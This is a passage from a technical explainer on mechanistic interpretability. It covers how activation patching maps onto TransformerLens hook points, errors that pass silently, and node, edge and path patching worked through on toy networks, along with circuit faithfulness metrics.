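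Tracing doesn't separate the heads' contributions, because a traced graph contains only operations the program performs, and `c_proj` combines all 12 heads in one multiplication. Attention scores can also be missing from the graph. Hugging Face normally computes attention with a fused routine called sdpa, which goes from queries, keys and values straight to z without returning the scores to the surrounding code. TransformerLens loads models with the slower "eager" routine, which makes the scores available as an ordinary tensor.

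### From reimplemented models to TransformerBridge

Before version 3.0, TransformerLens contained its own transformer, HookedTransformer, and loaded the weights of GPT-2, Llama and other models into it. This gave all the models the same hook names, so an experiment written for one model could run on another. But developers had to reimplement every new architecture, and any difference from the original code could introduce a bug.

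In April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced TransformerBridge as the replacement for HookedTransformer. TransformerBridge loads the Hugging Face model itself and wraps it in a uniform set of hook points. An architecture adapter maps the original model's modules to standard components. For GPT-2, it maps `transformer.h.8.attn` to `blocks.8.attn`. TransformerBridge supported 48 architectures at release, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 of the library appeared. HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but the developers intend to remove it later.

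However, TransformerBridge doesn't run all of the original code. According to the source in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026), the GPT-2 attention wrapper splits the fused matrix into separate query, key and value layers and recomputes the attention step by step, so the fused layer itself no longer runs. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* still lists a hook point for that layer's output, `blocks.{i}.attn.qkv.hook_out`. Going by the May 2026 source, a function attached there would never run.

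A head's query has a different address under each system:

| System | Name | Tensor shape | Index for head 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face with PyTorch hooks | output of `transformer.h.8.attn.c_attn` | [batch, position, 2304] | columns 384–447 |
| HookedTransformer | `blocks.8.attn.hook_q` | [batch, position, 12, 64] | head 6 |
| TransformerBridge | `blocks.8.attn.q.hook_out` | [batch, position, 12, 64] | head 6 |

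TransformerBridge also accepts many of the older names as aliases, but its documentation is inconsistent about when. According to the migration guide from TransformerLens, the old names work without further steps, but according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, they work only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. That call also changes the model's weights by default, so the new names are safer for anyone who wants the original weights.

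Edges into a head need further settings, because all heads in a layer normally read the same tensor. Calling `set_use_split_qkv_input(True)` gives each head separate copies of that tensor for its queries, keys and values. The copies appear at `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input` and `hook_v_input`, and in GPT-2 small the tensor at each hook has the shape [batch, position, 12, 768]. The 36 copies per layer correspond to the 36 head inputs per layer in the graph with 32,491 edges. Calling `set_use_attn_in(True)` instead makes one copy per head for all three, as in the graph with merged inputs. The two settings can't be on at the same time.

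For the other end of an edge, `set_use_attn_result(True)` computes each head's output separately. These tensors use a lot of memory. At 1,024 tokens and 32-bit precision, saving every separate query, key and value input in GPT-2 small takes about 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 38 megabytes for the stream at the start of every layer. Some architectures don't support splitting the query, key and value inputs. DeepSeek's recent models compress keys and values together, and according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, no single point in them corresponds to the input of the queries, keys or values.

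### Mapping an edge from head 5.5 to head 8.6

The edge from head 5 in layer 5 (written 5.5) to the key input of head 6 in layer 8 (8.6) shows how these pieces fit together. Both heads are part of the IOI circuit. TransformerLens by default adds a start token to the 14 tokens of the IOI prompt, which makes 15 positions. With compatibility mode and split inputs switched on, the relevant tensors are:

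| Quantity | Name | Full shape | Select | Selected shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z of head 5.5 | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` | [1, 15, 12, 64] | head 5 | [1, 15, 64] |
| Output matrix of head 5.5 | `blocks.5.attn.W_O` | [12, 64, 768] | head 5 | [64, 768] |
| Key input of head 8.6 | `blocks.8.attn.hook_k_input` | [1, 15, 12, 768] | head 6 | [1, 15, 768] |
| Key of head 8.6 | `blocks.8.attn.k.hook_out` | [1, 15, 12, 64] | head 6 | [1, 15, 64] |

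Multiplying z by the output matrix gives a tensor of shape [1, 15, 768], which contains the vector head 5.5 adds to the residual stream at each position. The key input of head 8.6 has the same shape because it is a sum that includes head 5.5's output. Multiplying the output matrix of head 5.5 by the key matrix of head 8.6 gives the edge's virtual weight.

To patch the edge, the researcher calculates head 5.5's output on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, then runs the clean prompt again with this function attached to `blocks.8.attn.hook_k_input`:

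```python
def patch_edge(k_in, hook):
    k_in[:, :, 6, :] += out_corrupted - out_clean
    return k_in
```

Only the key copy for head 6 changes. The other 35 copies in layer 8 keep their clean values, and so does the residual stream that passes to later layers. The attention layer also adds a bias, a constant vector that doesn't belong to any one head. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels when we take the difference between them, and we don't need to assign it to a head.

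An edge at a single position needs a number in place of the second colon. That number depends on whether a start token is added to the prompt. The second "John", for example, has index 9 without the token and 10 with it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* identifies this setting as the usual cause of off-by-one positions.

The function above is correct only if the key input contains the stream before layer normalisation. According to TransformerLens, it does in compatibility mode. Without that mode, the copies come from the attention module's input, which GPT-2 has already normalised. In the earlier example of a stream with two numbers, one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). Suppose the first would write (1, 0) on the corrupted input. The patched stream should then be (1, 4), which normalisation turns into about (0.34, 1.37). Adding the difference,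 (−2, 0), after normalisation instead gives (0.85, 1.13) + (−2, 0) = (−1.15, 1.13). The code runs without an error because the shapes match, but the first number has the wrong sign.

The same experiment is possible with PyTorch hooks on the Hugging Face model, though it takes more steps. The researcher records the stream entering layer 8, adds the difference in head 5.5's output, passes the result through the layer's normalisation, multiplies it by head 6's 64 key columns in `c_attn`, and adds their bias. A hook on `c_attn` then writes the new key into columns 1,152 to 1,215 of its output. A researcher can therefore intervene on a value without a hook point by recomputing the steps from it to the next value that has one.

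### Errors that raise no exception

With many mistakes in this mapping, the program still runs normally and gives plausible numbers. The most damaging are probably hooks that never run, because a researcher can mistake the lack of effect for a finding. In TransformerLens, the `hooks()` method of TransformerBridge skips names it can't find, so a misspelled name causes no error and the output is identical to the clean run. The same class's `add_hook` method does raise an error. Even with the correct name, hook points for neuron activations in models with gated MLP blocks work only in compatibility mode with processed weights.

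Settings can fail in a similar way. In some model families, including Llama, TransformerBridge copies its configuration for each layer, so editing the main configuration by hand may not change the layers. The methods that begin with `set_use_` update all the copies.

A name can also lead to the wrong tensor. TransformerLens lists the older name `hook_resid_mid` as an alias for the attention layer's output, but in the code reference it refers to the input of the second normalisation, which is the whole residual stream after attention. Both tensors have the shape [batch, position, 768], so patching one with the other's values raises no error. Pythia models have no such intermediate stream because their attention and MLP layers run in parallel. The name `hook_post` is also ambiguous, since it refers to the neuron activations in an ordinary MLP block but to the layer's final output in a mixture-of-experts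 layer.

Indices can also be wrong. GPT-2's code stores its weight matrices with inputs as rows, the reverse of PyTorch's standard linear layer. Since the output matrix is 768 × 768, someone who assumes the usual layout can extract 64 columns instead of 64 rows, transpose them, and get a matrix with the right shape but the wrong weights. Mistakes are easier to make in models with shared keys. Suppose 12 heads share four sets of keys and values, so that set 2 serves heads 6, 7 and 8. If each head has its own copy of a single input for queries, keys and values, TransformerLens computes the shared keys and values from the first four copies. A patch to copy 2 then changes the query of head 2, as intended, but also the keys and values of heads 6, 7 and 8.

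Weight folding changes what an activation means. In compatibility mode, TransformerLens by default rewrites the weights into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. Layer normalisation in GPT-2 first rescales the stream to a vector n, then multiplies it by learned numbers γ and adds learned numbers β. A key is

W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n + (Wβ + b)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal. Folding moves γ and β into the key weights, so the normalisation now outputs only n. The keys are the same as before. But if a researcher saves the normalisation's output from an unfolded model and patches it into a folded one, γ and β take effect twice.

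Folding can change what an ablation does. Each head adds a constant bias to its values, and because attention weights sum to one, the full bias ends up in z. Setting z to zero removes this bias in the original model, but not after folding, which moves it into the layer's output bias. Patching in values from another run of the same model avoids this problem because the bias is present in both runs.

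Compatibility mode also subtracts the mean from the unembedding matrix. This shifts all logits at a position by the same amount, so the probabilities and the logit difference used for IOI don't change, but the raw logits won't match Hugging Face's even if everything is right. Some models, such as Gemma 2, pass their final logits through a function that limits their size. The shift would change the results for these models, so TransformerLens skips this step and prints a warning.

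Small numerical differences are usually harmless. TransformerLens reports a drift of about 0.001 between the eager and sdpa attention routines at 32-bit precision, because they perform the operations in a different order. Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive. They replace an MLP block with several alternatives, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one runs. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports that the absolute error in the logits of Mixtral, a model of this type, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 at half precision, and recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision. A change of expert also makes an intervention hard to interpret, because a tiny patch can have a large effect that is weak evidence of the patched component's usual contribution.

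A hook function can also edit the wrong copy of a tensor. In PyTorch, `x = z[:, :, 5]` shares memory with `z`, so overwriting `x` in place also changes `z`. With `x = z[:, :, [5]]`, PyTorch makes a copy, and overwriting it has no effect on the model unless the function puts the result back into `z`. If `x` shares memory with `z` and `z` comes from a saved clean run, overwriting `x` in place also changes the saved values, and later comparisons use those changed values.

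### Checking the mapping

The simplest check is to patch a run with its own values, which must change nothing. For the edge from 5.5 to 8.6, the researcher uses the clean output in place of the corrupted one, so the function adds zero. If the function instead subtracts the old value and adds it back in separate steps, rounding can leave a difference, which should be far below 0.001. This check catches functions that return the wrong tensor or disturb other entries. A hook that never runs also passes, so the researcher also adds large random numbers at the same address and confirms that the output changes. A counter inside the function can confirm that it ran exactly once.

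The researcher can check the head index and the output matrix by setting the z of head 5.5 to zero and measuring how the attention layer's output changes. The change should equal the negative of the output calculated for that head. If the calculation used a transposed matrix or a neighbouring head, the two would not match.

On the reader's side, layer 8 has 12 × 15 × 15 = 2,700 attention scores for the 15-position IOI prompt. If the patch changes the key input of head 8.6 only at position 10, it can change only the five scores between that key and the head's queries at positions 10 to 14. If any other score in the layer changes, the patch has reached a query or another key.

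Patching every edge into the key input at once is also a useful test. Head 8.6 has 105 possible sources: the input, 96 heads and eight MLP blocks. Replacing all their contributions with corrupted values must reproduce the corrupted run's key for head 8.6. A discrepancy points to a missing source or to a patch on the wrong side of normalisation. The test of a single head is still needed, because swapping the labels of two heads in the same layer leaves the total unchanged and this test would miss it.

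Finally, the wrapped model should agree with the original Hugging Face model when both use the eager routine. If they disagree only after compatibility mode is turned on, the option `no_processing=True` helps to find the cause, because it keeps the older hook names but leaves the weights unchanged. If the error disappears with this option, it comes from the weight processing; otherwise, it comes from the wrapper or the hooks. Compatibility mode changes the weights in place and can't be undone, so each comparison should start from a freshly loaded model.

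## How do interventions on a node, an edge and a path differ?

Patching replaces a value while the network runs, and that value can feed many later inputs. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer feeds 409 inputs: 396 inputs of later heads, 12 MLP blocks and the output. Node patching sends the replacement to all of them. Edge patching sends it to only one, and the others receive the original value. Path patching confines the change to one route from the network's input to its output. The three methods can therefore give quite different results, even with the same component and replacement value.

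### Three patches on the toy network

In the toy network, A outputs 2x, B outputs the square of x + A, and the network outputs x + A + B. Writing out B gives

output = x + A + (x + A)²

A appears twice because it has two readers. Giving the two occurrences different names makes it possible to change one without the other:

output = x + A_out + (x + A_B)²

On the clean input (x = 1), both equal 2. On the corrupted input (x = 0), A is 0, which is the replacement value.

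| Patch | A_out | A_B | B | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 9 | 12 | – |
| Node A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Edge from A to B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Edge from A to the output | 0 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 2 |

Patching a node is the same as patching all its outgoing edges with the same value (*How To Do Patching Fast*). The post presents the AutoCircuit library and proposes the name "edge patching".

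*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines an edge as a triple of the source node, the receiving node and the receiving node's input that the source supplies. Ablating the edge replaces only that input. When the receiving node is an attention head, the third item specifies whether the input is the query, key or value.

Path patching usually starts from the network's input. In the toy network, x reaches the output by four paths: directly, through A, through B, and through A and then B. Corrupting x along only the last path gives an output of 4. In this network, that is equivalent to patching the edge from A to B, but the two operations can give different results in deeper networks.

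Statisticians distinguished interventions on nodes, edges and paths before interpretability researchers needed to. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) defines all three, and treats node interventions as a special case of edge interventions and edge interventions as a special case of path interventions. Its example of an edge intervention is giving smokers nicotine-free cigarettes. If smoking affected the heart only through nicotine, these cigarettes would affect the heart in the same way as not smoking, while the effects on the lungs stayed the same.

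### Total, mediated and direct effects

The three losses in the table have standard names. The loss of 10 from patching node A is A's total effect. The loss of 8 from patching the edge from A to B is the indirect effect, or the effect mediated by B. The loss of 2 from patching the edge from A to the output is the direct effect.

The direct and mediated effects add up to the total here because the output is a plain sum, but they need not in general. If the output were A × B, the clean output would be 2 × 9 = 18. Patching the edge from A to the output would give 0, a loss of 18, and patching the edge from A to B would give 2 × 1 = 2, a loss of 16. Patching both would give 0, so the total effect is 18, not 34. The effects add up only if the second is measured with the first patch in place, which gives 18 + 0 in this case. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define direct and indirect effects this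 way. Language models normalise the stream before they compute the logits and convert logits to probabilities nonlinearly, so the order of patching can matter for them too.

An edge patch puts the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. Patching the edge from A to B makes B behave as if A were 0, while the output still receives A = 2. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that experiments generally can't test the assumptions behind such mixed outcomes, with logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception. A neural network resembles the logic gates because a researcher can run it on both inputs and combine the values.

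Direct and total effects can differ a great deal in real models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, chooses the letter of the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effects on the logits. When the researchers patched each of the 45 as a node, they found that the total effects followed the direct ones "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head 18 in layer 24 had a very large total effect, most of it indirect, because later heads use the information it moves to the final token to form their queries.

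The researchers had no satisfying explanation for the two components at the top. Later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong, but the researchers didn't test this. Some of the gap between direct and total effects could also come from how they were measured. For direct effects, the researchers multiplied each component's output by the unembedding and held the normalisation scale fixed. For total effects, they patched in values from another prompt and let the rest of the model respond. The case of head 18 is clearer, since further experiments identified the heads that use its output.

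A total effect of zero is also weak evidence that a node is unused, because its direct and mediated effects can cancel. If the graph omitted B and included its computation in the edge from A to the output, all 10 points of A's effect would count as direct.

### Patching any set of edges in one run

The input to each reader is a sum of source outputs, so patching an edge takes one addition and one subtraction:

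patched input = reader's input + (source's patch value − source's current value)

For the edge from A to B, this gives 3 + (0 − 2) = 1, as in the table. Lieberum and colleagues apply the same rule in Chinchilla before normalisation, where the input is still a plain sum.

The word "current" matters when there are several patches. Suppose a researcher patches the edge from x to A and the edge from A to B, again with corrupted values. A now receives 0 and outputs 0, so B's input before its own patch is 1 + 0 = 1. A's patch value and current value are both 0, so the rule leaves the input at 1. If the researcher subtracted A's clean value of 2 instead, B would receive −1. B squares its input, so its output is 1 either way, but in most networks the mistake would change the output. The earlier patch from head 5.5 to head 8.6 could safely use the clean output because nothing upstream of head 5.5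 had changed.

*How To Do Patching Fast* extends the rule to any number of edges, using a method that it credits to earlier work by Li and colleagues. First, the program runs the model on the corrupted input and stores the output of every source. (The stored values could come from elsewhere, such as averages over a dataset.) Then it runs the model on the clean input and stores the sources' current outputs as they become available. Each reader has a mask, which is a list with one number per source: 1 if the edge from that source is patched and 0 if it isn't. Just before the reader runs, the program adds the selected differences to its input. For reader r, with patch values P and current values C,

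input_r = Σ C_s + Σ m_rs (P_s − C_s)

where both sums run over the sources s that come before r, and m_rs is the mask entry. In code, this is a single operation on whole tensors:

```python
def patched_input(stream, mask, patch, current):
    # mask: [sources]
    # patch, current: [sources, batch, position, 768]
    diff = patch - current
    return stream + (mask[:, None, None, None] * diff).sum(0)
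```

In the toy network, A's mask has one entry (for x), B's has two (for x and A), and the output's has three (for x, A and B), which makes one entry for each of the graph's six edges. To patch the edges from x to B and from A to the output, the researcher sets B's mask to (1, 0) and the output's to (0, 1, 0). B then receives 3 + (0 − 1) = 2 and outputs 4. The output is (1 + 2 + 4) + (0 − 2) = 5.

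One run is enough to patch any set of edges, for two reasons. The graph has no cycles, so every source is computed before its readers. Each mask changes only its own reader's copy of the input, so patching one edge never prevents or undoes the patching of another. Masks of all zeros reproduce the clean run and masks of all ones reproduce the corrupted run, which makes a convenient check.

In GPT-2 small, the mask for the key input of head 8.6 has 105 entries, one for each of its sources, and the masks of all readers together have 32,491. The memory needed to store the sources' outputs is manageable for short prompts. At 14 tokens and 32-bit precision, the patch values for the 157 sources take about 6.8 megabytes per prompt, and the current values take the same amount. At 1,024 tokens, each set takes almost half a gigabyte.

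In the *AutoCircuit* library, a user lists the edges to patch and calls the model once. *How To Do Patching Fast* reports that, on a two-layer model with half a million parameters, the library ran the ACDC search much faster than ACDC's own code, which relies on hooks. The post warns that this is not a clean test of the masks, because AutoCircuit also saves time by caching layers. (It adds that ACDC's code counts some "direct computation" and "placeholder" edges that AutoCircuit leaves out. This fits the earlier explanation of the 432 extra edges in ACDC's total.)

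The method tests one set of edges per run, so measuring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small separately would take 32,491 runs. Gradient estimates need only a handful of runs, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, but they are approximate.

### Path patching and the unrolled tree

Patching an edge changes the input to one node, but the change then spreads to everything downstream of that node. To confine the change to one path, researchers rewrite the graph as a tree, an operation that *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) calls Treeify. Wherever several nodes read the same output, Treeify copies the node that produced it, along with everything upstream, so that each reader has its own copy. This repeats until no output has more than one reader. Each copy of the input then belongs to exactly one path.

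Their running example has the same shape as the toy network. Replacing A with 2x and numbering each occurrence of x gives

output = x₀ + 2x₁ + (x₂ + 2x₃)²

The tree has four copies of x, two of A and one of B. The copy x₀ belongs to the direct route, x₁ to the route through A, x₂ to the route through B, and x₃ to the route through A and then B. If all four copies of x are 1, the output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, as in the ordinary network. Setting only x₃ to 0 changes the output to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

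Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the tree to test claims about which routes matter. They feed the original input to the routes claimed to matter and a different input to the rest, then measure how much the output changes. If only the route through B mattered, the toy network would still output about 12 with x₂ = 1 and the other copies at 0. It outputs 1, so the claim is badly wrong.

They use the same replacement input on all the unimportant routes, partly so that routes that cancel in the network also cancel in the test. Suppose x reaches a component by two routes, one direct and one through another component that outputs −x. The receiving component adds the two, so the sum is always 0 and the routes together have no effect. If both routes use the replacement x = 5, the sum is still 5 − 5 = 0. If the direct route uses 5 and the other uses 3, the sum is 5 − 3 = 2, and the test shows an effect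 that the network doesn't have on any single input.

#### How the cost grows with depth

The number of routes rises quickly with depth. If a network's components run one after another and each reads everything before it, a route can pass through or skip each component, so n components give 2ⁿ routes and ten give 1,024. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can enter any of the 12 attention heads through one of three inputs or skip them all, which gives 37 options. It can also enter or skip the MLP block, which brings the total to 74 options per layer. Over 12 layers, that makes 74¹² routes, or about 2.7 × 10²², even without separate nodes for token positions.

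Some tests require less computation because many copies of a node receive identical inputs. In the test of the route through B, both copies of A receive the corrupted input, so the program computes A once and reuses the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite this reduction in computation as another reason to use a single replacement input. The amount of computation grows exponentially when the copies receive different mixtures of clean and corrupted inputs, because each mixture must be computed separately. For this reason, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the approach as often intractable in practice and leave it out of their experiments.

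### Two routes through one MLP

In the toy network, each route can be patched through a single edge. The copies x₀ to x₃ correspond to the edges from x to the output, from A to the output, from x to B, and from A to B. A slightly deeper network shows where this correspondence ends. It has two early heads, C and D, one MLP block, M, and two later heads, E and F. There are no other connections between them:

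C = x, D = 2x

M = (C + D)²

E = M, F = 10M

output = E + F

On the clean input x = 1, M is 9 and the output is 9 + 90 = 99. On the corrupted input x = 0, everything is 0.

Suppose a researcher wants to corrupt two routes, one through C, M and E and the other through D, M and F. E should then receive the value of M computed with C corrupted, which is (0 + 2)² = 4. F should receive the value of M computed with D corrupted, which is (1 + 0)² = 1. The correct output is 4 + 10 = 14.

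| Patch | M as read by E | M as read by F | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 99 |
| Edge from C to M | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| Edge from D to M | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Both of these edges | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route through C, M and E | 4 | 9 | 94 |
| Route through D, M and F | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Both routes | 4 | 1 | 14 |

Edge patching can't produce the last row in one run if its only stored values come from the clean and corrupted runs. During a run, M has a single current value, which is 9, 4, 1 or 0 depending on which of its incoming edges are patched. Each later head can receive either that value or a stored one (9 or 0), so E can't receive 4 while F receives 1. *How To Do Patching Fast* uses two routes of this form as its example of a path intervention that edge patching can't express.

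The change can be sent along either route alone. Patching the edge from C to M is not enough, because the change also reaches F and the output falls to 44. The post instead starts from the corrupted input and patches clean values into every edge outside the route. M then receives the corrupted C and the clean D, and outputs 4. E receives this 4, while F receives the stored clean value of 9. The output is 4 + 90 = 94, as required.

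The post's general rule is that edge patching works whenever all copies of a node have the same input. In the single-route case, entirely clean copies are not a problem because their values are already saved. Problems arise when a node has to be computed on two different mixtures. A researcher can still get 14 by running the model once with C's edge patched and once with D's, saving M each time, and then giving E and F the saved values in a final run. But each additional mixture needs another computation, and the number of mixtures can grow exponentially in a deep network.

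A subgraph records which connections a circuit uses, but not which incoming edge goes with which outgoing one. Suppose someone claims that only these two routes matter. Together, they use all eight edges of the network, so a list of their edges describes the whole network and gives the full output of 99. Keeping the two routes clean and corrupting the other two gives a different result. E receives (1 + 0)² = 1 and F receives (0 + 2)² = 4, so the output is 1 + 40 = 41.

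Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested the two-head induction circuit in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, on 100,000 text samples. On their scale, an account of the circuit scores 0% if it does no better than assuming that the induction heads' inputs don't matter, and 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every token. The simplest account scored 28.2%. In that account, an induction head gets its queries and values directly from the token embeddings and its keys from one first-layer head that records the preceding token.

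They then allowed more routes through the eight first-layer heads. Information about a token could now reach the queries or values through a head at the same position, and information about the preceding token could reach the keys through any of those heads. The score rose to 48.6%. A first-layer head now feeds both the value and the key of an induction head at the same position. The value route uses the first-layer head's output with only the current token clean, and the key route uses its output with only the preceding token clean. The first-layer head is therefore computed on two mixtures, like M in the example.

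The score reached 73.5% with longer stretches of preceding text and some extra routes into the keys of one induction head. An increase was expected, because adding routes tends to raise the score and including all of them gives 100% by definition. It is more informative that the textbook circuit left out so much of what these heads do. One of the heads also seems to repeat earlier words without matching what came before them.

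(Causal inference has a name for a related difficulty. Suppose a treatment affects a variable, and one route onward from that variable belongs to the effect under study while another does not. The variable then has to respond to the treatment on one route and ignore it on the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls it a recanting witness. If there is one, the effect of the chosen routes can't be worked out from ordinary data, even when no hidden variables interfere. In a neural network, the researcher can compute the variable twice.)

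### Two meanings of path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced the term "path patching" in their work on the IOI circuit, but they used it for something different from patching a single route. They pick a sender, which is an attention head, and one or more receivers, which are the query, key or value inputs of later heads or the final residual stream. They then run the model four times:

1. on the corrupted prompt, to record the sender's output;
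2. on the clean prompt, to record the outputs of all heads;
3. on the clean prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value, to record what each receiver would now get;
4. on the clean prompt a last time, with the recorded values given to the receivers and everything after them recomputed.

In the third run, the MLP blocks and layer normalisations are not frozen, so they respond to the change in the sender, and their new outputs reach the receiver along with the sender's own. The procedure therefore blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head, but leaves open those that pass through MLP blocks.

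Suppose A in the toy network is an attention head, B is an MLP block, and the receiver is the output. Wang and colleagues' procedure sets A to 0 and lets B recompute, which gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Patching the edge from A to the output keeps B at 9 and gives 10. The output falls by 10 in the first case and by 2 in the second, though researchers might describe both as measuring A's direct effect on the output. If B were a head, Wang and colleagues' procedure would freeze it, and the two results would agree.

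Three MLP blocks, in layers 5, 6 and 7, lie between head 5.5 and the keys of head 8.6. A route can pass through or skip each block, so the procedure covers 2³ = 8 routes. The `patch_edge` function shown earlier covers only the route that skips all three. Its simple rule also can't replace the third run, because the change in the receiver's input now includes the MLP blocks' responses and no longer equals the change in the sender's output.

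The procedure patches a single edge if the graph's only nodes are attention heads, but it patches a set of paths in the component graph. Wang and colleagues used it to find the heads with the strongest direct effects on the IOI answer, meaning effects that involve no other head. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. The results don't separate what head 9.9 writes to the residual stream from how the MLP blocks in layers 9, 10 and 11 respond to it.

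Later papers use the term "path patching" in both senses and in some others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to any set of complete paths in any computational graph. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) treats MLP blocks as components alongside the attention heads, so it can test whether an MLP block affects the logits without going through later components. *Observable Propagation* (2023) scores one path at a time and describes its implementation as slightly different from that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), defines path patching as an intervention on a specific path that leaves the rest of the network untouched, and cites the IOI work as an application. That definition doesn't mention the MLP blocks that Wang and colleagues let respond to the intervention.

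The version with senders and receivers is still used, but it is slow. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Each receiver has three inputs, so there are 28,512 possible connections, and each needs its own third and fourth run. In practice, researchers work backwards from the output and test only the inputs of heads they have already found. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, shorten the search further by first using a method that needs less computation to discard unimportant heads. It scores heads by their weights and activations, and one version measures how much the activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. This removed 56% of the search space on average and reduced the computation for path patching by 60% to 93%. The resulting circuits overlapped substantially with those from the full search but were not always identical.

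The type of patching also varies between papers, and sometimes within one. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that three patched nodes, one patched edges and two patched paths. The seventh, the IOI study, used path patching to find the circuit but node patching to evaluate it. Patching nodes outside the circuit leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those missing from the circuit diagram. The evaluation could therefore reveal a missing head but could not show whether the arrows between heads were right.

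## What else must be stated before an intervention is defined?

To define an intervention, a researcher must state which values replace those on the cut edges, as well as which edges are cut. Suppose a claimed circuit in the toy network consists of three edges: from x to A, from A to B, and from B to the output. Testing it means cutting the other three edges. The output is 4 if the replacement values are zeros, and 34 if they are values recorded on another input, x = 3. The full network outputs 12, so the choice of replacement values determines whether the circuit looks much too weak or much too strong.

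Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices: the granularity of the graph; whether to replace nodes, edges or paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether to put corrupted values into a clean run or clean values into a corrupted run; and whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. A complete specification must also state the metric, anything held fixed during the run and, for generated text, the step at which the change applies.

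### Running a circuit alone

Conmy and colleagues give the usual definition, in which the network runs on the clean input, edges in the circuit work normally, and every other edge carries the value it had on the corrupted input. In the toy network, with x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the corrupted one, A receives 1 and outputs 2. B receives 0 from x and 2 from A, so it outputs 4. The output node receives that 4 and two zeros.

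The edge from B to the output belongs to the circuit, but it carries the 4 that B has just computed, not the 9 from the clean run. The common summary of this rule, "clean values on the circuit's edges, corrupted values on the rest", is therefore slightly misleading. Putting the stored 9 on that edge would make the output 9 and credit the circuit with the effect of the edge from x to B, which it doesn't contain. Researchers therefore have to specify which values the network recomputes and which it holds fixed. They also have to specify whether they freeze normalisation scales, as some do, and which components they exempt from ablation, such as the MLP blocks in the IOI study.

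This definition replaces the circuit's complement, meaning everything outside the circuit, during a clean run. Miller and colleagues list three other combinations. The toy circuit gives these results:

| Run | Edges replaced | Replacement | Output | Output if only the circuit mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Complement | Corrupted values | 4 | 12 |
| Clean | Circuit | Corrupted values | 1 | 0 |
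| Corrupted | Circuit | Clean values | 11 | 12 |
| Corrupted | Complement | Clean values | 4 | 0 |

The circuit looks almost complete in the third row and poor in the first. In the third row, the edge from B to the output carries the stored 9, but A has received the clean x and also sends its 2 directly to the output along an edge outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues warn about this kind of leak. Restoring a circuit in a corrupted run lets clean information travel through edges outside the circuit, whereas corrupting those edges in a clean run confines it to the circuit. Without more detail, the sentence "we patched the circuit and recovered 92% of the behaviour" could describe a circuit that produces only a third of the behaviour by itself.

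### From an output to a faithfulness score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the metric, C the circuit, N the full network, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network on the metric, and 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything. Wang and colleagues' score for the IOI circuit, by contrast, divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's and subtracts no baseline.

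If the toy network's output serves as the metric, the two formulas give very different scores:

| Replacement | Circuit | Empty circuit | Circuit ÷ full | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Averages over x = 1, 2 and 3 | 22 | 48 | 1.83 | 0.72 |
| Values from x = 3 | 34 | 90 | 2.83 | 0.72 |

In the second row, for example, f = (22 − 48) / (12 − 48) = 0.72. The baseline removes most of the difference between the last two rows, but not the difference between them and the first.

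Neither formula keeps the score between 0 and 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Whether 3.48 is good depends on the goal. A circuit can beat the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer, but it then misdescribes how the model reaches its answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, both computed over circuits of many sizes. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards high scores, while the area between the curve and 1 penalises scores either above or below 1.

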